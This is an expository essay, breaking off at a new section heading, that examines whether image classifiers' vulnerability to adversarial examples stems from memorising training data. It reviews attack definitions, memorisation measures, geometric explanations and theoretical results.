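# Whether adversarial vulnerability comes from memorising instead of generalising

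## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it, although its true class is unchanged. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) described the effect in deep networks, and researchers later found it in models as simple as logistic regression. The effect is puzzling because the same models do well on ordinary test data. One explanation is that they memorise their training set, or quirks of it, instead of learning what the members of a class have in common, and that attackers find inputs that the memorised material doesn't help them classify.

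People have meant several things by the claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from memorising instead of generalising, and they have often treated evidence for one version as evidence for another. Nearly all of the evidence comes from supervised image classifiers (models trained on pictures labelled by class) and from simple mathematical models.

The standard example is a photograph of a panda, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave to GoogLeNet in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet is a neural network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It classified the photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, choosing each direction to raise the network's error, and the network classified the result as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence; the review *Adversarial Examples*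 (2018) gives both figures. A step of 0.007 matches the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, and nobody can tell the two pictures apart by eye. The definition does not require the change to be invisible, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out. The change can be visible as long as the true class stays the same and the model gets it wrong.

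### Natural and adversarial error

Suppose that inputs x and their true labels y come from a distribution D, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives. Its natural error is the ordinary test error, the chance of a wrong label on an unaltered input:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

An attacker may add a change δ to the input, provided that δ stays within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed under a stated norm. The panda attack used the maximum norm, under which no single pixel value may move by more than ε. The adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some change within the budget makes the model wrong:

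$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\neq y\,]$$

Making no change is always within the budget ε, so adversarial error is never lower than natural error. Increasing ε can raise adversarial error but never lower it, so a figure reported without its ε means very little.

Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so researchers run an attack and count its successes. The attack on the panda, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) takes many small ones:

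$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), θ is the model's weights, and α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which changing the input raises the loss fastest, and Π moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, but a failed attack proves much less, since a better search might have worked. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave some reason to trust PGD. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses for each image were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. That remains unproven, and any low measured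 adversarial error might still rise under a stronger attack.

Adversarial training means training on attacked versions of the training inputs instead of the originals. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the altered images the attack finds. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, correctly classified 46% of test images under a PGD attack. Its adversarial error was therefore at least 54%, which was considered a good result in 2017.

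### Three things people call memorising

In their survey *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven definitions of memorisation and complain that many authors use the word to mean learning or fitting. Three meanings matter for adversarial vulnerability.

The plainest form of memorising is fitting wrong labels. Most large training sets contain some label noise, meaning wrong labels, whether random or made by human annotators. A model interpolates the data when it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. If it returns "frog" for one mislabelled truck, it must have stored something about that particular picture, because no general rule about trucks leads to that answer. Interpolation that lowers test accuracy only slightly or not at all is called benign overfitting.

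A model can also memorise a label that is perfectly correct. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put a number on this. For a training method A, a training set S and the i-th example in it, the memorisation score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model trained on the whole set gets the example right. The second is the same chance for a model trained without that example. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score is above a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

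An example gets a high score when the rest of the data gives a model little help in predicting its label. A set of bird photographs may hold a single picture of an uncommon species seen from an odd angle, and a model trained without that picture would have little basis for classifying it. Such examples make up the long tail, the many kinds that each occur only a few times in a dataset. Feldman argues that an accurate learner has to memorise them. A kind that appears once among n examples may never recur, or it may make up about one in n of all future cases. A single example isn't enough to tell which, and ignoring all such kinds reduces accuracy. In his numerical example, with 50,000 samples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i), about 17% of the samples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to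 fit them is roughly 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner. The score does not distinguish rare, correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones, because the labels of both are hard to predict from the rest of the data.

In its loosest sense, memorising means relying on features peculiar to the dataset. For example, if every boat in a collection floats on bright blue water, a classifier may learn to treat blue as a sign of a boat. The test images usually come from the same collection and show the same blue water, so natural error stays low. The memorisation score also stays low, because removing one boat picture leaves many others with blue water. Neither of the usual measurements detects this kind of memorising, so a claim that it has occurred is hard to check.

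### Three things people call generalising

"Generalising" most often means doing well on test data from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers report either the natural error or the generalisation gap, which is the difference between training and test error. The word can also mean predicting the right label even when an attacker perturbs the input, which is low adversarial error. A third meaning is doing well on a different distribution, such as photographs from another country or another kind of camera.

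A network can generalise well and still fail on inputs that look just like the regular ones, because a test set samples inputs as they occur, and an input that an attacker has tuned to one particular network almost never occurs on its own. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* presented this as an apparent contradiction, which is resolved once the first two meanings are distinguished.

The phrase "memorising instead of generalising" also implies a choice between two things that a model can do together. The kind of learner Feldman describes does better on the test set because it memorises rare examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model combine features.

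### The random-label experiment

Interest in whether deep networks memorise grew largely out of one experiment. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a class picked at random. The random labels had no connection with the pictures, so there was no general rule to learn. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% training accuracy. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels and no other change, the same network again reached 100% training accuracy and scored 85.75% on the test images.

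Zhang and colleagues found that training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network got 95.20% of the training labels right without being tuned for the task. The networks could also fit images of pure random noise. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. Regularisers, which are meant to keep a model to simple solutions, mostly failed to prevent the fitting, though AlexNet did not converge on random labels with weight decay turned on. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples in d dimensions.

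Feldman shows that the average memorisation score, taken over examples and over draws of the training set, equals the expected generalisation gap. In the two CIFAR-10 runs, the gap was about 90 points with random labels and about 14 with true labels, which means average scores of about 0.9 and 0.14. An average of 0.14 is what the network would get if it had memorised one label in seven outright and inferred the rest. These are rough figures from a single training set, but the network and its settings were the same in both runs, so the labels alone account for the large difference.

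The experiment showed that networks have the capacity to memorise, but not whether they use it when the labels are real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sums up how the results look today by saying that the learning algorithm does not have a simple class of models and yet generalises well. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that on the whole networks do not memorise real data, or at least not in the same way. They trained a network from 100 random starts, each time for a single pass over the data. With real data, the network repeatedly got the same examples right or wrong. With noise in place of the images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. When they randomised some of the labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, so the network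 learned shared patterns first and fitted the noise afterwards.

### The argument as a chain

The memorising explanation can now take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Supervised training lowers error on the training examples and gives no credit for anything else.
2. The model has enough capacity to reach low training error by memorising.
3. What it memorised holds only near the training data.
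4. Attackers search outside that region.
5. Training is a non-convex problem, so nothing guarantees that it will arrive at a better solution.

The premise about the training objective is the least controversial. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) explains that the usual objective averages error over known examples. This is sensible only if those examples represent the inputs the model will face, and an attacker deliberately supplies inputs they don't represent. If this is right, adding attacked inputs to the objective, known as adversarial training, should reduce adversarial error. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it reduced a handwritten-digit network's error under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But we would expect the same fall if ordinary training neglected inputs close to its examples for any reason, whether or not memorising was involved.

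The argument first mentions memorising when it discusses capacity. If spare capacity causes the vulnerability, smaller and more strongly regularised models should be harder to fool, and a vulnerable model with little room to memorise would be a counterexample. Goodfellow and colleagues found one when they trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones, where the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Their finding concerns networks under adversarial training, so it doesn't show that large networks are robust by default, but it does make it hard to treat capacity itself as the fault.

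The next premise is that what a model memorises holds only near the memorised examples. This implies that failures should gather around those examples, and that models trained on different examples should fail in different places because they memorised different things. Yet the same adversarial example often fools models with different architectures or different training subsets, which Goodfellow and colleagues regard as the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. This is evidence against any version of the premise that relies on single memorised pictures. It is much weaker evidence against the version about quirks of the whole dataset, since every subset contains them. The clearest refutation would be a model that an attacker could fool even though it had no wrong labels to fit and no generalisation gap.

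If attackers search outside the region that the training data covers, adversarial examples should be improbable under the training distribution. Finding them among high-probability inputs would refute that premise. Goodfellow and colleagues lean towards the view that adversarial examples are improbable, and compare trained classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data and fake everywhere else. But they reject overfitting as the cause and blame the models' largely linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up to one large change in the output. So someone can accept that adversarial examples are improbable and still deny that memorising has anything to do with them.

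*Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (2019) contrasts support vector machines with neural networks, and the appeal to non-convexity rests on this contrast. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the choice of optimiser does not affect the resulting classifier. Training a neural network is non-convex, so the optimiser's path determines which local optimum it reaches and therefore where the decision boundary lies. If this explains adversarial vulnerability, networks that fit the training data equally well should differ in adversarial error depending on how they were trained. It would not be an explanation if every solution the optimiser could reach were equally fragile. The logistic regression model for 3s and 7s was fragile even though its training problem is convex, so vulnerability does not require non-convexity, although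 non-convexity may make it worse.

### What "comes from" could mean

Saying that vulnerability comes from memorising could be any of three causal claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

A single vulnerable model that memorised nothing would refute the claim that memorising is a necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability. The logistic regression comes close to being such a model, but a defender of the claim can still reply that it relied on features peculiar to its dataset, which is the sense of memorising that ordinary measurements miss.

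If memorising is a sufficient cause, every model that memorises is vulnerable. A single interpolating model with low adversarial error would refute that, provided both sides accept the perturbation budget and the attack used to measure the error.

The weakest claim is that memorising contributes to vulnerability, meaning that more memorising, with everything else held fixed, raises adversarial error in some class of cases. Counterexamples do not refute this claim. Testing it requires an experiment that changes the amount of memorising and as little else as possible. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) makes a claim of this kind. It says memorised label noise is one of two sources of vulnerability, and supports this with simple theoretical models and experiments.

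### Two opposed verdicts

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to memorising. They argue that models kept growing without enough added regularisation, while the common datasets stayed small and uniform. On their view, a high test score is poor evidence of generalisation because a benchmark's training and test images are so similar. They answer the objection that different models fail on the same inputs by arguing that overfitting need not be random, and that models that overfit the same sparse data can go wrong in the same way. The argument explains why test accuracy doesn't reveal the vulnerability. Its weak point is the claim about capacity, because logistic regression is fragile despite its low capacity, and robust networks need extra capacity.

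*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credit Arpit and colleagues with showing experimentally that models which memorise more are more vulnerable. Arpit and colleagues measured the share of held-out images that had a differently classified point within 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. That share was higher in networks whose training data contained more noise, and it rose sharply as a network moved from fitting real data to fitting noise. However, they used the measure to gauge how complicated the decision boundary was, and they compared the network's two predictions with each other, not with the true label. Noisier training also made the networks less accurate. The result is suggestive evidence that label noise contributes to vulnerability, but it doesn't explain why networks trained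 on clean labels are vulnerable.

Wei and colleagues conclude the opposite, that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability. They attribute the vulnerability to non-robust features, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) does. These are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. They infer their conclusion from other people's work and did not test it, and they say that studies of memorisation and adversarial attacks are lacking. I would not put much weight on the conclusion, because showing that non-robust features cause vulnerability does not show that nothing else does, and because at least one of the studies they describe as lacking, *How benign is benign overfitting?*, had been out for four years by 2024.

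A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), states flatly that memorising mislabelled examples hurts adversarial robustness, though it too calls the theory under-explored. It distinguishes this noise from examples that are merely atypical. The two surveys disagree less than their wording suggests, because the earlier one denies that memorising in general is the source of adversarial vulnerability, while the later one claims that one kind of memorising does harm. Both could be right if fitting label noise adds to a vulnerability that non-robust features would cause anyway.

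## Whether adversarial inputs are improbable inputs

The memorising argument assumes that attackers search outside the region the training data covers, and the usual support for this is that adversarial examples are improbable. That can mean that the inputs the model gets wrong have a tiny total probability, so an input drawn at random from the data distribution is almost never one of them. It can also mean that each adversarial input has low density under that distribution, so natural inputs are sparse around it. Low test error establishes the claim about total probability, but it is not evidence about the density at any particular adversarial input.

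In high dimensions, a region can easily have high probability density but contain almost none of the total probability. Gaussian noise, which shifts each coordinate by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve, is densest at its centre. But in thousands of dimensions almost no sample lands near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume.

### Pockets

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are improbable yet lie close to nearly every test image. They described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever find, and compared them to the rational numbers, which make up a vanishing share of the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

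Experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, show why the idea that adversarial inputs are improbable was attractive. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, fooled a small two-hidden-layer network on every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced an error rate of 0%. If errors are that close to the original images and random noise still misses them, it is natural to think they occupy small, scattered regions.

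*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) takes the comparison with rational numbers literally. It considers a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative, and is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. This classifier scores perfectly on randomly chosen real numbers, yet every one of them has adversarial neighbours arbitrarily close to it. The idea of adversarial pockets is therefore coherent, but Tanay and Griffin ask why a deep network would learn such a strange rule and what mechanism would create the pockets. The original suggestion doesn't explain either.

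A network could not follow that rule exactly, because its output changes continuously with its input. Every confident error is therefore surrounded by a small pocket of further errors. Fitting individual wrong labels might create such pockets, in which case memorising would explain how they arise. But the observations may not require pockets at all.

### How a 1% error rate puts an error nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples follow from the errors a model makes on noisy images. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of a correctly classified image, and the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. Suppose also that the misclassified inputs fill a half-space (everything on the far side of a flat boundary), as they do for a linear classifier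 with two classes.

Only one direction matters here, the one that runs straight from the image to the boundary. Along any single direction the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy is misclassified when its shift in that direction exceeds the distance d to the boundary, which happens with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to μ gives

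$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away. (These are straight-line distances, not the maximum norm used in the panda example.) The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, n, but a typical noise vector has length σ√n, which grows with n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 dimensions, so the typical length is about 55σ. With σ = 0.1, the noisy images lie about 5.54 from the original and the nearest error is only 0.23 away, more than twenty times closer.

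In three dimensions, typical noise would have length 0.17 and the nearest error would still be 0.23 away, slightly beyond the noise. In high dimensions, the nearest error is much closer than the length of typical noise, because random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, with roughly σ in each, while an attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that leads to the error.

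The half-space also extends without limit on the far side of the boundary, so it isn't a pocket. Noisy copies rarely enter it only because they rarely move far enough in the one direction that leads to it. Lowering the error rate doesn't help much. Cutting it ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, moves the boundary from 2.33σ to about 4.75σ, which roughly doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

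The same example shows how the two senses of "improbable" differ. Under the noise distribution, errors as a set have a probability of only 1%, but the density is far higher at the error the attacker picks than at a typical noisy image. At 2.33σ, where that error is, the density is about a fifteenth of the density at the centre. At 55σ, where nearly all the noisy images are, it is lower than at the centre by a factor of about 10^667.

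The digit results that suggested pockets also fit this account. An average change of 0.058 over 784 pixels has a total length of about 1.6. If a flat boundary lies 1.6 away, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has to push the image sixteen standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it, which in practice never happens. A flat boundary would therefore also give an error rate of 0% under noise and 100% under attack.

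### Whether real networks behave this way

The half-space formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks do not have, so Ford and colleagues checked it against real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used a PGD attack to look for the nearest error. They tested ordinarily trained networks and networks trained on noisy images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as well as an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance to the error the attack found was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted.

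The formula fits individual images less closely. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim at any class found an error at 0.024, ten times closer than the poodle estimate. So the formula gives the right scale for the distance to one class boundary, but an image has many boundaries.

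Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. It applies to the noisy copies of an image, not to the clean image at their centre. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error set. The median distance from a copy to the nearest error equals this limit when the errors fill a half-space, and it is no larger for any other error set with the same total probability. A model with errors scattered in small pockets would therefore typically be more fragile than one whose errors all lay beyond a flat boundary.

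This lets us test the pocket hypothesis. If errors were finely scattered, the distances from noisy images to the nearest error should be much smaller than the limit. In the five models that Ford and colleagues measured, the distances were close to the limit. The test is not conclusive, because PGD could miss small, isolated error regions and so overestimate the distance. Still, the errors that attackers find look like parts of large connected regions.

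Ford and colleagues' half-space picture describes most of the networks they tried well, with one documented exception. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small perturbations better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

The calculation removes the need for a special explanation of why the errors are so close. It doesn't explain why the error rate in noise is above zero, and memorising could still be part of the reason.

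### Measuring density

The claim about density needs different evidence, because noisy images are not natural images. One direct test is to train a generative model on ordinary images and use it to estimate the distribution's density at a given image. Song and colleagues did this for PixelDefend (2017), a defence against adversarial examples. They found that attacked images mostly had lower densities than clean ones. The defence moves an image back towards denser regions before classifying it.

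Adversarial examples tend to have low probability density, but so do harmless noisy images, so low density can't be the whole reason a classifier fails. Small scattered changes to pixel values make almost any photograph less probable, whether or not they fool the classifier. At a noise level where a network still classifies 99% of noisy copies correctly, those copies are much further from the original than the nearest adversarial example.

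Many researchers state the claim in terms of a data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. Nudging one pixel of a photograph at random usually moves the image off the manifold, while turning the photographed object slightly keeps it on. If all adversarial examples were off the manifold, they would all have low probability density. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that this can't explain every case, because Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) also found adversarial examples on the manifold. An adversarial example on the manifold could have appeared in the test set. It is an ordinary test error found by deliberate search, so anything that causes ordinary test errors, including memorising, can cause it.

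### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation of how errors come to lie just off the manifold. We can picture natural images as a flat sheet in the middle of a room. They claim that training produces a boundary between cats and guacamole that lies almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the guacamole. We might have expected a vertical wall that cuts across the sheet instead. To turn a cat into an apparent guacamole, an attacker moves it a tiny distance straight down through the dimpled boundary. The result doesn't look like guacamole, since real guacamole lies elsewhere on the sheet.

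Shamir and colleagues explain the boundary's shape by how training proceeds. A network starts with a randomly placed boundary, and each misclassified example pulls the boundary towards itself. After many pulls from both classes, the boundary lies close to the sheet. Bending it slightly up or down at each cluster of images is then easier than building a complicated wall. On CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from training images to the boundary fell during the first passes over the data and then roughly levelled off.

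The attacks that Shamir and colleagues measured started from correctly classified test images, which were not in the network's training data. A dimple that also covers cat images outside that data reflects something the network has learned about cats, rather than one memorised training example.

To test the model on real data, they used an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) to estimate the manifold near each image. They then compared the length of each adversarial change with the length of its component along the manifold. They also ran attacks restricted to the manifold and measured how much larger the changes had to be.

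| Dataset | Ratio expected of a random direction | Measured ratio, whole change to on-manifold part | On-manifold attack distance, relative to a free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 |

Attacks confined to directions off the manifold had to move inputs only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted attacks did. This shows that a network's nearest errors are mostly off the manifold, and Shamir and colleagues take it as strong support for their model. But the results in the random-directions column weaken the stronger claim that training exploits off-manifold directions.

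In a space of n dimensions with a manifold of k dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to the manifold when k is small, and the expected ratio is √(n/k). If a network were equally sensitive in every direction, both measured columns would match the expected one. The measured ratios roughly match for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with only CIFAR-10 exceeding the expected value, and fall well below it for MNIST. Off-manifold attacks may be easier simply because there are so many more directions off the manifold than along it. Shamir and colleagues measured ratios of 33 and 18, against an expected 4.9, but only on synthetic images they generated from curved surfaces.

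The on-manifold attacks also raise a problem of definition, because an adversarial example has to keep its true class. One attack turned a handwritten 7 into a 9 by drawing a loop at the top. The result looks like a 9 to a person, so its true class has arguably changed. Some of the distance that an on-manifold attack covers is the distance to a real member of another class, so the network's new answer may be correct.

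### How much of the space a class takes up

Most possible images look like television static, and a classifier has to give each of them some label. Salvatore and colleagues studied how much of this space a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all the inputs to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They summarise the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

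$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If all the variance lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If it is equal in all D directions, the ratio is D.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% test accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. For a standard ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a class such as "cat" fills so much of image space that every other image is close to it, and that this is why adversarial examples exist.

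Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of differing robustness, those with lower adversarial error had lower-dimensional classes that were further from random static, as predicted. Even the most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, far above 10. A few of the images sampled from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

The dimension counts need some caution because the samples start as static, which already varies equally in every direction and so has a participation ratio close to 3,072. For the least robust networks, the distance from the static to a confident "cat" was close to zero, so the samples barely changed, and a ratio of 3,060 may mostly measure the static. Samples for robust networks have to move further and can become less like static, so the two confirmed predictions may both reflect this difference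 in distance. In the strict geometric sense, every region where a network is that confident has the full 3,072 dimensions, because the network's probabilities change continuously and a small enough move in any direction keeps them above 0.9.

Almost any image of random static has another image very close to it that an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues show that networks for which this distance is larger also tend to have larger distances from natural images. They also tested CLIP, which learns to match images with text and has no fixed list of classes. The region of images it matched to a string of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". CLIP can hardly have memorised pictures of a meaningless string, so the size of these regions doesn't seem to depend on stored examples.

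### Input size

If adversarial vulnerability comes from the number of dimensions, giving a network more pixels should make it easier to fool. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this on three image collections: vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten image generators. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attacker needs to fool a network on 90% of the images it classifies correctly.

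The change required to fool the most robust network at each image size fell as images grew, by a factor of about six for food images and more than twenty for generated images. Accuracy on clean images usually improved with image size, even as vulnerability per pixel rose. We would not expect this if the vulnerability came from poor generalisation in the usual sense.

However, the result depends on measuring change per pixel. A 400 × 400 image has about 39 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 one, so a change of the same total length would be about 39 times smaller per pixel. The most robust food classifier at both sizes was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network. The total length of change needed to fool it rose from about 2.0 at the smaller size to about 5.2 at the larger. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on the generated images, it fell from about 0.29 to 0.16. Distances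 between whole pictures also grow with the pixel count, here by a factor of about six, so even the food classifier became easier to fool relative to the size of its inputs.

Theorists have tried to show that high dimensions make adversarial examples unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss a bound by Shafahi and colleagues, who consider classes spread over the cube of all possible images. An input of class i is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

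$$1-U_i\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where Uᵢ is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. When Uᵢ stays moderate, the probability approaches 1 as the budget grows. But natural images crowd into a tiny part of the cube, and that makes Uᵢ enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of each class and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. With realistic perturbation sizes, the bound then drops below zero and no longer guarantees anything.

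So high-dimensional geometry alone does not force classifiers of natural images to be fragile, and a robust classifier may exist. The fragility may come from how data and geometry interact or from how networks work, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave that open.

### Memorised or unconstrained

If a network fails mainly on low-density inputs, one possible explanation is that it memorised its training examples and learned nothing useful to apply elsewhere. Another is that training didn't determine what the network should do on those inputs, so its behaviour there comes from something else, such as its initial weights. If memorisation is to blame, more data from the same distribution should help, because each stored example would matter less. If training left the behaviour unconstrained, more data of the same kind won't help, but changing the initial weights might.

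Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the behaviour is unconstrained in a simple case. All their data lie on a flat subspace P, with ℓ of the d input dimensions perpendicular to it. The network is

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Training starts from random weights wᵢ and changes only those. Each step of gradient descent has the form

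$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j$$

where η is the step size, the xⱼ are training inputs, and the numbers cᵢⱼ depend on how badly the network currently fits each one. Every xⱼ lies in P, so every step does too. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never moves from its random starting value, however long training lasts.

An attacker can use those leftovers. Moving the input perpendicular to P has no bearing on its true class, but it changes the output through the untrained parts of the weights. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one direction perpendicular to P can flip the label of any input in P, apart from a choice of sign and length. The length needed is at most

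$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k}\sqrt{\frac d\ell}$$

where k counts the active neurons that favour the other class. When ℓ and k are sizeable fractions of d and m, this is proportional to the network's output, which for inputs near the boundary is small compared with the length of the input itself. The more perpendicular directions there are, the smaller the change that suffices.

The proof holds for any number of training examples, with or without label noise. The network could be trained on unlimited data from P, classify all of it correctly and still be fragile, and the direction that makes it misclassify inputs would come from its random starting weights. So in this setting, failing on improbable inputs is not a sign of memorising.

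Two remedies follow from the proof. One is to start from smaller random weights, which leaves a smaller perpendicular part after training. The other is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the perpendicular part at every step while fitting the data does nothing to restore it. Because the penalty works here by shrinking weights that fitting the data leaves unchanged, its success against attacks need not be evidence for the memorising explanation, even though such penalties are usually regarded as a treatment for overfitting. In experiments on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights in a three-layer network increased the distance to errors off the subspace and made almost no difference to the distance along it.

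The theorem covers only two-layer networks with a fixed output layer, and it requires many more perpendicular directions than neurons. It also assumes that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace, which real images don't. For CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%, so the remaining directions still contain a little variance and training can have a weak effect along them.

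An experiment by Shamir and colleagues also appears to conflict with the theorem. When they placed synthetic data on a flat subspace, adversarial steps pointed almost entirely along the subspace, with a ratio of 1.0001. The theorem bounds the size of the perpendicular part, not its share, so the two results can both hold if training made the network far more sensitive along the subspace than its leftover weights made it in other directions. Still, the experiment shows that untrained directions are not always the easiest to attack.

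Other evidence also suggests that training determines a network's behaviour only on the kinds of input it includes. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on images with severely altered contrast, where its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network. Both kinds of image are improbable under the original data distribution, but the improvement on noisy images did not carry over to those with altered contrast.

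Memorising becomes a more plausible explanation when the training data includes noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images, adding fresh Gaussian noise each time an image was used. The network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5% on equally noisy test images, while an ordinary network scored 95% on clean test images. Noisy images were part of the network's training distribution, yet it recognised the ones it had trained on much better than new ones. Memorising would produce a gap like this.

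## How fitting wrong labels makes a classifier vulnerable

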